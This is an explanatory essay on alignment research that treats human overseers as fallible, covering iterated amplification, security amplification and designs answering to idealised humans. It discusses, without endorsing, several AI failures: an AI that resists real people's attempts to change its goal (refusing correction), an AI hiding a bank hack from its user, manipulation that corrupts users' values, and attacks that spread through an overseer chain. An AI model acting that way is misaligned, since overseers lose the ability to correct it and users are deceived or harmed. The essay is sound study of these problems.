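# Designing AI alignment schemes that do not assume human overseers are safe

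## Why might a well-meaning human overseer be unsafe, and what must AI designers do about it?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. A large part of the difficulty is specifying what people want. A programmer can score a chess program by its wins and losses, but nobody has written a formula for good advice or a well-run company, so designers rely on human judgement. People demonstrate a task, compare two answers or veto an action, and the system learns from what they do. An AI system's *overseer* is the person whose judgements train, guide or correct it, and its *user* is the person the finished system should help. One person can be both, though an engineer at a large company will usually oversee a system for strangers.

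*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from the AI company DeepMind, describes a method that relies on the user's judgement. A reward model learns from the user's feedback to score behaviour as the user would. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then trains an agent to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. If the user's feedback contains a mistake, the reward model can learn it and the agent can act on it. Iterated amplification also depends on a person with sound judgement. In this scheme, an AI learns to imitate a human working with AI assistants, and the cycle then repeats.

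Wei Dai, a researcher who publishes mostly on the forum LessWrong, objected to this starting point in a short post of 13 December 2018. Dai argued that many known AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, which he called *human safety problems*. These problems have little to do with malice. A kind and careful person, like a machine-learning system, can behave badly in situations unlike those they learned from.

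Dai therefore argued that designers should not assume humans are safe and then try to prove by mathematical induction that each stronger AI those humans train and work with is also safe. The proof fails if the initial assumption is false. He also argued that designers should check whether a method makes people's flaws worse than another method would before they settle on it. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that even an aligned AI could leave the future worse than it would have been if people had simply become more intelligent. He asked designers to "address" human safety problems and avoided the word "solve" because a full solution may not exist.

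Dai also saw an opportunity for designers to transfer power from probably unsafe humans to AIs designed from the start to be safe, or to build AIs that strengthen the safeguards people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection.

### Two ways to damage a person's values

Three days later, on 16 December 2018, Dai described two human safety problems that he thought other researchers were neglecting. Alignment does not solve these problems under the definition that Paul Christiano, the inventor of iterated amplification, had published that April. By that definition, an AI is *intent-aligned* with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like them is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges.

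An AI aligned in this sense could still corrupt its user's values by accident. *Value corruption* is a change in a person's values that the person would have rejected on careful reflection beforehand. Dai expected such corruption because machine learning systems have two familiar weaknesses, and Dai saw no reason to think that human values are free of either. The first is *distributional shift*, a change from the situations a system learned from to new ones, in which it may fail. The second is *adversarial examples*, inputs that a person chose or a search found because the system misjudges them, such as a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice.

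Dai described several ways a helpful AI might trigger these problems. It could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development cannot keep up and their values give more or less random answers. It could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. An AI that tries to find out what its user most wants is searching over possible outcomes, and it may find an adversarial example, an outcome that the user rates very highly for bad reasons. An AI asked for moral arguments may produce one that is wrong and extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new addictions and disruptive technologies would arrive without AI too, but he worried that AI would by default speed up their invention more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle them.

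The other neglected problem is deliberate manipulation, which can come from unaligned AIs or from AIs aligned to other people. If Alice stands to gain from changing Bob's values, an AI that faithfully serves her will help her do it. Dai thought that the attacker has the easier task, because an AI can easily check whether Bob now behaves as Alice wished and learn from the result. Bob's own AI has no comparable test for telling manipulation apart from useful information or honest discussion. Bob could cut off all contact, including with other humans who may be passing on an AI's words, but then his moral development would suffer.

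Dai added that the contest favours people with simple values. Someone who is certain of what they want can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, but someone who has complicated values and expects to learn more about morality can't safely do the same. A commenter asked whether this was one case of a more general danger, that powerful AIs might harm the world by competing even if each is aligned with somebody. Dai replied that AIs might escape that danger by cooperating very well, perhaps even by merging, but the terms of any merger would reflect each side's strength beforehand, so people with proper moral uncertainty would negotiate from a weaker position.

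### A game with creatures in it

One reader of Dai's first post argued that he had the safeguards backwards, because reflection is the dangerous part and gut feeling is the check on it. The reader's example was that a grand theory of society may imply that a whole class of people should be killed, which people instinctively feel is wrong. Dai answered with a thought experiment. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer in the future and discover that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May you switch it off?

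Dai then varied the case. You might save the game's state before switching off, perhaps with no intention of ever resuming. You might be unable to save it but able to recreate the same creatures by rerunning the program from a short number called a pseudorandom seed. Identical creatures might live in many other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy, some of which will certainly run forever, or in a second copy on the same machine. You might also owe the creatures something while the game runs, such as preventing their suffering or giving them happier lives than they would otherwise have.

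The variations are hard because they separate three things that always happen together when a human being dies: the person's experiences end, the information that made up that person is destroyed, and someone unique is lost. People have never needed to decide which of these makes killing wrong. If a game is saved before it is switched off, the creature's experiences end but its information survives, and if a second copy is running, the creature was never unique. People relying on instincts that serve them well in ordinary life may have no answer here, or a strong answer that depends on how the question was phrased. Refusing to switch anything off is not a safe default either, Dai noted, because if switching off is permissible, refusing could waste a great deal of computing power that might have created more value elsewhere.

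If an AI system asks an overseer about such a case, the overseer will probably give some answer, and the system will learn from it. Dai accepted part of the reader's point. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, and he came to think of instinct and explicit reasoning as checks on each other.

### How far does the comparison with machine learning go?

Dai bases the comparison on the idea that a human mind can itself be seen as a machine intelligence, which evolution put together with little foresight, at least partly from modules that resemble machine-learning systems. Christiano asked what this adds. He wrote that everyone already agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, by the standards they would endorse on reflection. He also thought that the details of the problem and the available remedies look quite different from those for security flaws in machine-learning software.

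Dai replied that the comparison had changed his estimate of how common the failures are. He had previously thought of them as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour only in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly all around it. If failures are rare, a designer can find the worst of them and work around each. Dai's new view calls for different engineering, because nearly any large change to a person's circumstances would lead to bad behaviour, and a powerful AI routinely makes large changes.

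Christiano's view was close to this. He accepted that human judgement may fail critically outside some range of comprehensible situations, and had allowed for this in his earlier work. He also suggested one reason for concern, that human values may have become robust to the kinds of change that occur in nature but be much less robust to other kinds. He described his remaining disagreement with Dai as a mild quantitative one about how important and tractable the various problems are.

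Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong at all. A classifier errs when its label differs from the truth, but for alignment a person's values *are* the truth that the AI should match. The commenter also doubted that people rank alien situations at random, and expected to be indifferent between them. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but said that we regard some values as more arbitrary than others. A value that you learned in childhood about familiar things seems less arbitrary than one that you hold because a cosmic ray once struck your brain, and a value extrapolated at random resembles the second kind. He then revised his view, suggesting that our values apply to mental models of the world, so in a sufficiently alien situation our model-building breaks down before we value anything. On this view, our ordinary beliefs are vulnerable too. For example, ineffective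 charities might be adversarial examples against the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He agreed that quick intuitive judgements will go badly wrong in strange environments, but people can also reason explicitly and know what they know, which should let them notice that they are facing something like an adversarial example. Dai conceded that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it, and it is often wrong in the short and medium run. It also has its own adversarial examples, which are persuasive but false arguments. Intuition can catch some of these, but in motivated reasoning both err in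 the same direction, and sometimes one is so confident that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that humans had already exploited this weakness in Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories, and an AI would search much harder for such arguments.

Shah agreed on balance but had one good reservation. Explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very far from those in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. So humans may be competent in a much wider range of situations than the analogy suggests, at least when reasoning explicitly. But when Dai asked whether anyone had tried to defend classifiers by having different kinds of system check each other, Shah recalled from conversations with researchers that adversarial examples tend to transfer between deep-learning architectures, so combining several mostly does not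 help. Methods closer to nearest-neighbour comparison seemed more robust, but he did not know whether anyone had combined them with deep learning.

Nobody in these exchanges measured anything, so the size of the safe region remains a guess. But the obligation Dai places on AI designers depends only on the weaker claim that powerful AI will put people in situations where their judgement fails and they may not notice. Christiano and Shah both found this claim plausible enough to deserve work. They disagreed with Dai more about who should do the work and how soon.

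### Is this a task for AI designers?

Shah distinguished getting AIs to do what we want from making the future go well, and he placed most of Dai's concerns under the latter. He expected an AI with the right motives to realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai answered that realising this is easy but helping is much harder. He asked Shah to think of the human as a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system could not safely ask such a human to approve arbitrary plans. It would have to break each question into smaller ones that the human can safely consider, and infer from the answers what the human would say about the whole. If it did this badly, its questions might corrupt the human. Shah proposed instead to gradually widen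 the range of things the AI does, with cautious humans deliberating at length before they approve anything with a large impact.

Shah thought the remedy was mostly to change what people do. He argued that if a user would, on reflection, want any given technical safeguard against value corruption, an AI that is trying to serve the user should provide it, so solving the problem of motive is enough. If the user would not want the safeguard even on reflection, it is unclear where the AI would learn what to do or why the user would run an AI that overrides their wishes.

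Dai replied with two examples. Designers could build an AI that helps with philosophical questions at least as well as with technical ones. A user could then ask it whether access to some technology is likely to corrupt them, or whether a moving moral argument is sound or just manipulative. Or researchers could solve metaethics, the question of what moral claims are and what could make them true, and build the answer into the AI. Such an AI would keep the right goal even if its user became corrupted, and could later undo the damage.

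The first example partly answers the dilemma. Any sensible user would want that help, but good motives do not enable an AI to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and somebody has to develop that ability. The help also does nothing for a user who never thinks to ask for it. Shah was very pessimistic about that case. If the people in charge of an AI see no need to solve *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well, he did not expect the AI to try to solve it for them. He wanted either to persuade those people through public writing about what should happen after advanced AI arrives, or to see a cautious group gain enough of a lead to impose caution on everyone.

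Dai thought this far too hopeful about coordination. He asked why humanity, if it can agree to hold back corrupting technologies, cannot also agree to delay AI until researchers have solved the problem of motive without rushing. Shah replied that AI development is already under way, whereas rules about the use of future AI would not have to overcome established habits. People more readily accept limits on things they do not have yet, he argued, and it is easier to postpone one new technology when another will arrive soon. Dai pointed to the awkward precedent of AI development itself, which was once new too, and asked whether it would have been reasonable then to count on people stopping it.

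Competition makes the problem worse because careless users may gain an advantage over cautious users, whose AIs will hold back options that might corrupt people. Shah accepted that this would make the problem harder. Dai also worried that a small number of corrupted people with powerful AIs could do enormous harm, even if most users were careful.

Dai also argued that AI developers are morally responsible for the problems they create. He said that a technology that made humans smarter would probably speed up moral and technological progress about equally, while AI is likely to speed up technological progress more. Shah agreed with both points but remained weakly optimistic that people would coordinate. He said he was quite uncertain about the whole area and did not think his own research should change. Christiano supported work on the problem but thought he was better placed to work on intent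 alignment. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they left very few people working on the problem.

### DeepMind's reply

Before writing his December posts, Dai asked DeepMind's safety team for its view of users who are not themselves safe. He asked in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the November forum post that announced DeepMind's plan for reward modelling. Dai wrote that a user's judgement is known to be good only for a narrow range of environments, and that an intelligent agent pursuing its rewards may change the user's environment until it lies far outside that range. He found no mention of this case in the paper's section on reward hacking, which is when an agent obtains reward in ways its designers did not intend.

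The question bears on the core of the method, which is to train further agents to help the user judge tasks too complex to judge unaided. In an example that Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, gave in the same discussion, one agent proposes a plan and a second names its largest weakness. This makes judging the plan easier, but the human still decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters.

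Leike called the problem obviously important. He wrote that designers who put a human in the loop have to be confident that the human is aligned, or at least that the human notices when their judgement is unreliable and turns to a fallback or asks for help. DeepMind was thinking about this, but it was "out of the scope of this paper", which dealt with aligning a single agent to a single user because the team thought that was the hardest technical part.

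Dai disagreed with this division of the problem. He asked Leike to imagine that the user is itself an AI with a *partial utility function*. A utility function scores every outcome by how good it is, but this one gives reasonable scores only within a narrow region. Outside it, the function returns a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation. A second agent that tries to help by finding the highest-scoring outcome may well choose one outside the region, because a random extrapolation can be higher than any reasonable score. Under a definition of alignment that ignores the user's own flaws, this helper counts as aligned with its user, and Dai expected many people to find that unacceptable.

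If Dai is right about this, a designer who sets human flaws aside has not yet stated what it means to align one agent to one user. Dai did suggest that Leike could defend the approach more modestly, by arguing that researchers cannot yet align an agent even to a user they assume is safe, and that they may learn something about the full problem from this easier one. He asked only that anyone who makes this argument say plainly what would remain unsolved.

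### Dai's priorities in 2025

Seven years later, Dai still considered these problems neglected. On 9 November 2025, he published a list of the problems he had tried over the years to make others see. Under human-AI safety, it includes distributional shift as a cause of human failure, the corrupting effect of power that AI might grant, and intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

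In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) explains why such problems matter somewhat differently than he had before. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while it remains open. Illegible problems are obscure or fall in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the AI without noticing them. Solving a legible problem can then do harm, because it brings release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. By the same logic, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

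The argument assumes that leaders stop for problems they understand. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter, on the list, thought that AI companies would decline even a finished solution to metaethics because the market would not reward them for using it. Dai was also very worried about this.

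In the same discussion, Dai said that pausing or stopping AI development should be plan A, and that making AI more competent at philosophy is part of plan B. He was wary of plan B because the skills that philosophy needs, such as precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion, are close to those that make an AI more capable in general, so work on them may speed up the development he wanted to pause. There may also not be enough time to improve these skills significantly. And he warned that it is much easier to make an AI *appear* philosophically competent than to make it competent, which could give its overseers a false sense of security.

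## Does iterated amplification inherit its overseer's flaws?

Iterated amplification is a natural test of Dai's warning because the argument for its safety is a proof by induction that starts from a human. The scheme aims to train AI systems for tasks that are too big for one person to perform or even judge, such as setting economic policy.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the scheme with a human expert, H, and an AI system, X. H receives a question and writes a smaller question whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it. After several such exchanges, H combines the replies into a final answer. X then learns to produce that answer directly from the original question.

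X begins by answering at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions a person can handle alone. Once X has learned to imitate those answers, H can delegate easy questions to it and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. As this repeats, H working with several copies of X remains slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning from the team's answers.

The team that X imitates grows quickly. Suppose H always consults two copies of X. After the first round, X imitates one person. After the second, it imitates a person with two such assistants, three people in all, and after the third it imitates seven. After 20 rounds it imitates 2^20 − 1 people, slightly more than a million, all copies of H. Christiano calls the idealised limit of this process *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH", in which a human can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies,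 and so on.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training procedure on five small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned them almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. But H was a hand-written program, which can't be persuaded to commit sabotage, so the experiments give no evidence about an H with human weaknesses.

### Where the proof needs a safe human

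Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) gives three conditions for the scheme to work. Amplification, in which the human overseer works with assistants, must preserve alignment. Distillation, in which a new AI learns to imitate that team, must preserve it too. Finally, at least some people must be able, with unlimited time and assistants, to eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could.

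The requirements on amplification and distillation together give an induction. If H and the current assistant are safe, they form a safe team. An AI that learns to imitate a safe team is also safe, and that AI becomes H's assistant in the next round. Cotra's conditions assume that H is aligned, and the argument relies on that assumption in every round because H leads every team. A flaw in H's judgement therefore affects the first assistant and also how each later team divides its questions and combines the answers.

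Christiano did not think the inductive step was obvious, even with a good H. In a 2018 exchange with Dai, he wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that he hoped to show that amplification preserves alignment but the argument was not trivial. *Universality and Security Amplification* gives an example in which H asks one assistant what the user wants and another which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but the description of the user's values is only approximate. An assistant that treats it as complete may find a plan that fits the description well but not what the user wants. It may even find that the plan works better if the user cannot correct the description.

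Christiano preferred a different question: "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" An assistant answering this can reject a plan once it notices that the plan would take away the user's ability to stop it. But H has to know to ask the question that way, and Christiano wrote that this requires a theory of which kinds of optimisation take control away from the user, as well as good sense. No such theory existed yet.

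Later work suggests that a chain of overseers is fragile even if the first one is trustworthy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses chains in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and less often as the gap grows. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. These failures come from the difference in strength alone, and there would be more if a message could corrupt an overseer's values.

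### How one bad input could spread

Some human failures happen by chance. Christiano imagines that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Other failures happen reliably whenever a person receives a particular message, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. He calls such a message an *attack*.

In a very large team, even rare random failures matter. Suppose each of N consultations independently goes wrong with probability p. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is one million, roughly the size of the team after 20 rounds in the earlier example, that chance is about 63%.

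Copies of H can guard against such lapses by checking one another. If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, a bad answer gets through only if two fail on the same question, which happens about three times in a trillion. The chance of at least one bad answer in a million questions then falls to about three in a million. But this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and an attack makes them fail together. As Christiano points out, if ten copies of a person read an argument that corrupts one, it will corrupt all ten.

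In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) warns that the first corrupted copy could try to spread an attack to other copies. For example, it might include the attack in its answer, which the copy that asked the question would then read. That copy could pass the attack on to whoever consulted it, and to its own assistants in any new questions it writes. An adversary might have hidden the attack in the original input, or one copy might have become corrupted by chance. Training does not remove the weakness, since an AI that imitates the human overseer well will also fail on the inputs that make the overseer fail.

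### Showing each overseer less

Christiano's remedy is *security amplification*, combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. The method limits how much of a problem each copy of H sees. One copy might handle a request about "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer that it can pass to other copies without looking inside. Other copies look at individual words and answer questions about them.

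Suppose H can split every question above some minimum complexity into simpler ones, and even the simplest attack on a person is more complex than that minimum. The group can then break any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person, and building groups out of groups raises the required complexity again.

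Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that an imagined random process picks Q. A question that turns up once in 10^8 draws therefore has a complexity of about 27 bits. A smaller question counts as simpler if it could have come from many larger ones. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If H splits each question into 16 parts, each part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected researchers to find a better one.

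He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30, and did not know where in between attacks would appear. He thought people could test the lower figure. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. Both thresholds are his estimates, not the results of such a search.

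Saunders translated the figures into lengths of text. An overseer limited to 10^8 possible inputs can receive any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, because 10,000² is 10^8. At 10^30, the limit is about seven words. Typical English is more predictable than random words, so the same limits allow roughly 10 and 38 words of it, respectively.

A persuasive false argument is harder to handle than a single dangerous phrase, because somebody has to judge the argument. In a 2016 essay, Christiano hoped that copies of H could judge arguments abstractly, by working out how to check whether a conclusion follows from two premises without looking directly at all three. He saw one possible obstruction, which was that H might find an argument convincing, then find it convincing again when reviewing an outline of how the first judgement went, and so on at every level. He found it very hard to construct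 a plausible example, and was not sure that such an argument would be bad. He later added a note that this way of dividing the work cannot succeed on its own.

A lookup table could replace an overseer who sees so little. Researchers could build it by recording what H does with each of the 10^8 possible inputs. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that this restricted overseer could do it. He thought the scheme would no longer be a way for AI to learn to reason from humans. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that. Christiano partly agreed. He wrote that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy core learned from people.

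Security amplification answers part of Dai's objection. It assumes only that a careful person is safe when reading a few words at a time, not that humans are safe in general, and researchers can test that narrower assumption. But limiting how much the overseer reads at once also removes much of what made a human overseer useful.

### What the small pieces lose

Dai made this objection in 2018, using translation as an example. A good translator can't write down everything they know about French. Much of that knowledge becomes available only when they read a whole sentence, so a team whose members each see a word or two will translate worse than one member who sees the whole sentence. Christiano accepted this and proposed to break tasks down anyway. He wrote that the result would be an "impoverished overseer", which might eventually be able to do no better than advise consulting a dictionary.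 The system could then learn to use outside sources, including human experts.

Dai argued that the same loss affects corrigibility. An AI is *corrigible* if it helps a person while keeping that person informed and able to correct it. Dai thought this requires building up a picture of the user, noticing when a request is ambiguous, and weighing the request against the user's morals and their need to stay in control. People do much of this using judgement they can't explain. An overseer who sees only fragments will take requests too literally without realising it.

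Dai did not think outside experts would solve this. If the AI shows them large pieces of a problem, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but if it shows them only small pieces, they can't use the knowledge it needs from them. He saw no clear way for an AI to learn corrigibility safely.

A finished AI has the same problem when it consults its user, because a badly chosen question might corrupt the person who answers it, as Dai warned Shah. This would come up often, since a corrigible AI in a fast-moving world will frequently be unsure what its user wants.

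Shah replied in a later exchange that the problem does not depend on AI, since a question that corrupts people would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it alone. That is true of any single question, but an AI could raise such questions much more often than people would think of them on their own. He also suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and its overseer had worked out a theory of value corruption. Dai doubted that an AI would be much help with such a theory unless people had already made progress on metaphilosophy. He argued that philosophers have no test comparable to the experiments engineers can use to check an AI's technical ideas, so they might not know whether the AI was helping or misleading them.

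### Can the user correct what goes wrong?

Christiano called Dai's objection to his scheme reasonable but not decisive. Dai thought corrigibility required an AI to understand a user about as well as a person would, but Christiano meant that the AI helps to the best of its abilities. Dai agreed that he had misread the term and added a note to his post.

In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank undetected because it does not know that the user would think this wrong. Christiano regarded this as incompetence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to object, or if it weakened the usual ways for the user to find out and give feedback. Since these failures require the AI to do something active, he thought designers had a better chance of preventing them than of preventing every misunderstanding.

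Christiano also hoped that a corrigible AI would tend to improve. Even an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can know that the overseer would want that idea to become more accurate. He calls the range of starting points from which this works a *basin of attraction*. He thought an AI could probably become competent enough to avoid hacking a bank, and that a mistake that serious would not be nearly enough to push it out of the basin.

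This reply works well for mistakes that a user can notice and undo, but less well for value corruption. If a badly judged question changes the user's values, the user may no longer see anything to correct. Some moral mistakes also can't be undone, such as running simulations whose inhabitants suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI could destroy value in this way while being aligned in his sense. He also acknowledged that even if researchers found a good core of reasoning, they would not know whether people's values can avoid drifting as they deliberate. Saunders noted that Christiano does not claim his approach would never lead to an unsafe, catastrophic action.

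### Training the overseer does not protect the user

In the discussion of Dai's December 2018 post, Shah hoped to deal with human safety problems by training AI overseers not to have them. Christiano replied that this could help with only one of the two roles humans play in iterated amplification, that of the overseer. Overseers teach the AI to reason corrigibly, because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to program it. Humans are also the AI's users, and a company can't replace its users with better ones, even though it can choose and train its overseers.

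For overseers, Christiano proposed training to make failures rarer, along with methods that tolerate the remaining failures, since he thought most human safety problems could not be removed. For users, he wanted more research on how to deliberate well and on which pressures corrupt values, as well as AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want. Institutions could also reduce the risk, for example if the designers of potentially manipulative technologies chose safer defaults. People could also try to give the wisest among them more influence.

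Dai asked whom the AI would then be corrigible to. Christiano's essay on corrigibility had described one person who trained the AI, could correct it and supplied its preferences, and the argument for a basin of attraction seemed to depend on the same person filling all three roles. Christiano answered that he usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains a system to answer questions helpfully for whoever asks. The system then answers what an agent should do to be corrigible to a particular customer, Alice. Christiano expected the result to be imperfect because the engineers' motives would be imperfect, as with other technologies.

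Dai doubted that "corrigible" was still the right word. Google's AI would not give Alice its source code or tell her how to hack into a bank, and it would certainly not let her modify it or shut it down. He suggested "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead. In the later exchange with Shah, he added that if AIs answer to overseers or their companies, those people will hold enormous power, which may corrupt them too. Shah agreed that this was a problem.

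Researchers have since paid little attention to security amplification. A commenter on Christiano's 2016 essay searched LessWrong for it and found one passing reference in three years. Another commenter replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well. In November 2025, a reader asked Dai whether anyone had made progress on the problems he had spent years describing. Dai answered that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification and attempted to solve them. Dai was not convinced that the attempted solutions work.

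## Would an AI that answers to idealised humans be safer?

In the same December 2018 post as his warning, Dai proposed keeping real people as the AI's teachers but giving the final say to *idealised humans*, people imagined in safe conditions who meet new experiences only when they choose to. His example is a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of someone's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. The emulated person would live with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual world. Nothing would force them into situations that their values can't handle, and no powerful outside agent could manipulate them.

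### A goal that the AI cannot yet compute

The design relies on the difference between a *terminal goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only as a means. The AI's terminal goal refers to the *reflective equilibrium* of a group of idealised humans, meaning the views they would hold once further reflection no longer changed their minds. An early AI can't work out what those views are, because simulating the group through what may be years of thought would take far too much computing power.

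Dai's solution is to give the AI, along with the goal, advice that for now it can serve the goal by learning from actual humans. The AI might imitate people, infer their values from what they do, or learn from them in some other way. As it becomes more capable, it can estimate more directly what the idealised humans would conclude. It can then drop the advice and work out its instrumental goals afresh from the terminal goal. Dai said a hint from Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, led him to the idea.

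An AI that answers to idealised humans treats real people's opinions only as evidence of what those idealised humans would want. It therefore has a reason to stop following real people once it can tell that they have become a poor guide, just as a navigator stops trusting a compass near a large piece of iron.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described an earlier design of this kind. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by pointing to a process that would work them out, instead of listing them. Christiano proposed putting an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values it eventually settled on. The emulation would have ample time for the philosophy that people are too short of time to do themselves. He did not consider this an adequate solution,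 but as far as he knew it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

Readers of Christiano's proposal disagreed about whether an AI could use such a goal. One argued that the AI would only have to reason about the likely result of the enormous computation, not run it. Another replied that in practice the AI might have to run it, and might consume the universe to get the computing power. Dai's advice gives the AI something feasible to do in the meantime, but the AI would still have a reason to collect computers. However, an AI with even a rough idea of what the idealised humans want should realise that they would object to it consuming the universe.

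### When everyone is wrong in the same way

Suppose an AI asks 1,000 people whether it may run simulations whose inhabitants suffer. At first, 900 object. Then a persuasive but false argument spreads, and all 1,000 come to believe that simulated suffering does not matter.

An AI that learns only from these people will adopt the new view, probably with more confidence than it held the old one, because they now all agree.

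A second AI might watch for contradictions. In summarising Dai's idea, Shah suggested that the AI could turn to the idealised humans once real people in unfamiliar situations began to contradict each other a lot. But in this example, two people picked at random disagree about 18% of the time before the argument spreads (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and never afterwards, so the corruption removes the signal that the AI is watching for. Dai objected to the summary for this reason. He wanted the AI to start inferring what the idealised humans would say as soon as it could. Shah changed his summary so that the AI would ignore real people's values once they differed from those of the idealised humans.

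The hybrid AI would estimate whether people would accept the argument if they met it in safe conditions and had time to examine it. If they would not, the number of real people who accept it makes no difference. This protection fails if the argument spreads before the AI can make such an estimate, because the hybrid then behaves just like the first AI and may start simulations that nobody can undo. Dai claimed only that the AI "has a chance" of becoming powerful enough to stop depending on people.

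### An AI that refuses correction

Real people might become corrupt at any time, in ways that an early AI can't detect. Dai therefore wanted the AI to protect itself from them even before it could consult its terminal goal directly. In particular, it should resist any attempt by real people to change that goal. Otherwise the 1,000 people in the example could rewrite the goal to refer to their present opinions instead of to the idealised humans.

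If an AI answers to idealised humans, mistakes in how its designers define those humans could be serious and hard to correct. The emulations might lack something important about the people they copy, or the virtual world they live in might slowly drive them mad. Even with perfect emulations, different ways of idealising the same person may lead to different conclusions, and the designers have to choose one. If they later tried to correct an error, the AI would treat this as an attempt by real people to change its terminal goal, and they had built it to resist such attempts. It could make an exception for changes that the idealised humans would approve, but it would judge their approval using the same faulty definition.

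The design thus gives up protection against careless designers in order to protect against corrupted people. AI companies that now tell their models to put human oversight first have made the opposite choice. Dai acknowledged the conflict, writing that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. His argument shows that human control has a drawback, but it gives no reason to think that designers will specify the idealised humans correctly on the first attempt.

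### Two suggested implementations

A commenter on Dai's post suggested two ways to build the hybrid from existing ideas. One uses *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has had time to prove or compute them. The method could apply to what a simulated person will say after a century of thought, because the program determines the answer but nobody has run it that far. The designers would specify the computationally demanding simulation and run it slowly. A logical inductor would use what the idealised humans have said so far in the simulation, and what ordinary people are saying in the real world, to predict what the idealised humans will say later.

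The inductor would learn how far to trust real people by comparing the two streams. This works only if the part of the simulation that has already run covers similar questions, because the predictor can suffer from distributional shift too. If the simulated people have spent a month discussing everyday ethics, their agreement with real people is weak evidence of what they would think of a new kind of mind.

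The other suggestion uses HCH, the tree of humans who consult copies of themselves. The people in the tree would try to predict what a group of idealised humans would say, using simulations, reports from real people or anything else available. For each report, they would ask how the speaker's circumstances differ from an idealised human's and whether something has compromised the information. This handles the example of the 1,000 people better, since someone would ask why they all agreed. But whoever investigates a corrupting argument may have to read it, which would again expose the tree to the attacks that Christiano tried to block with security amplification.

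### Would idealised humans judge well?

Shah at first trusted real people more than idealised ones. He argued that someone who lives through a situation often understands it better than someone who reasons about it from a safe distance. His example, from a blog post, was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who said that waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique. Hitchens accepted an offer to be waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, yet the experience taught him something that descriptions had not. Shah also used Dai's own argument against him, saying that the real world is a distributional shift for people who live in a sheltered one, so their judgement about it should be suspect.

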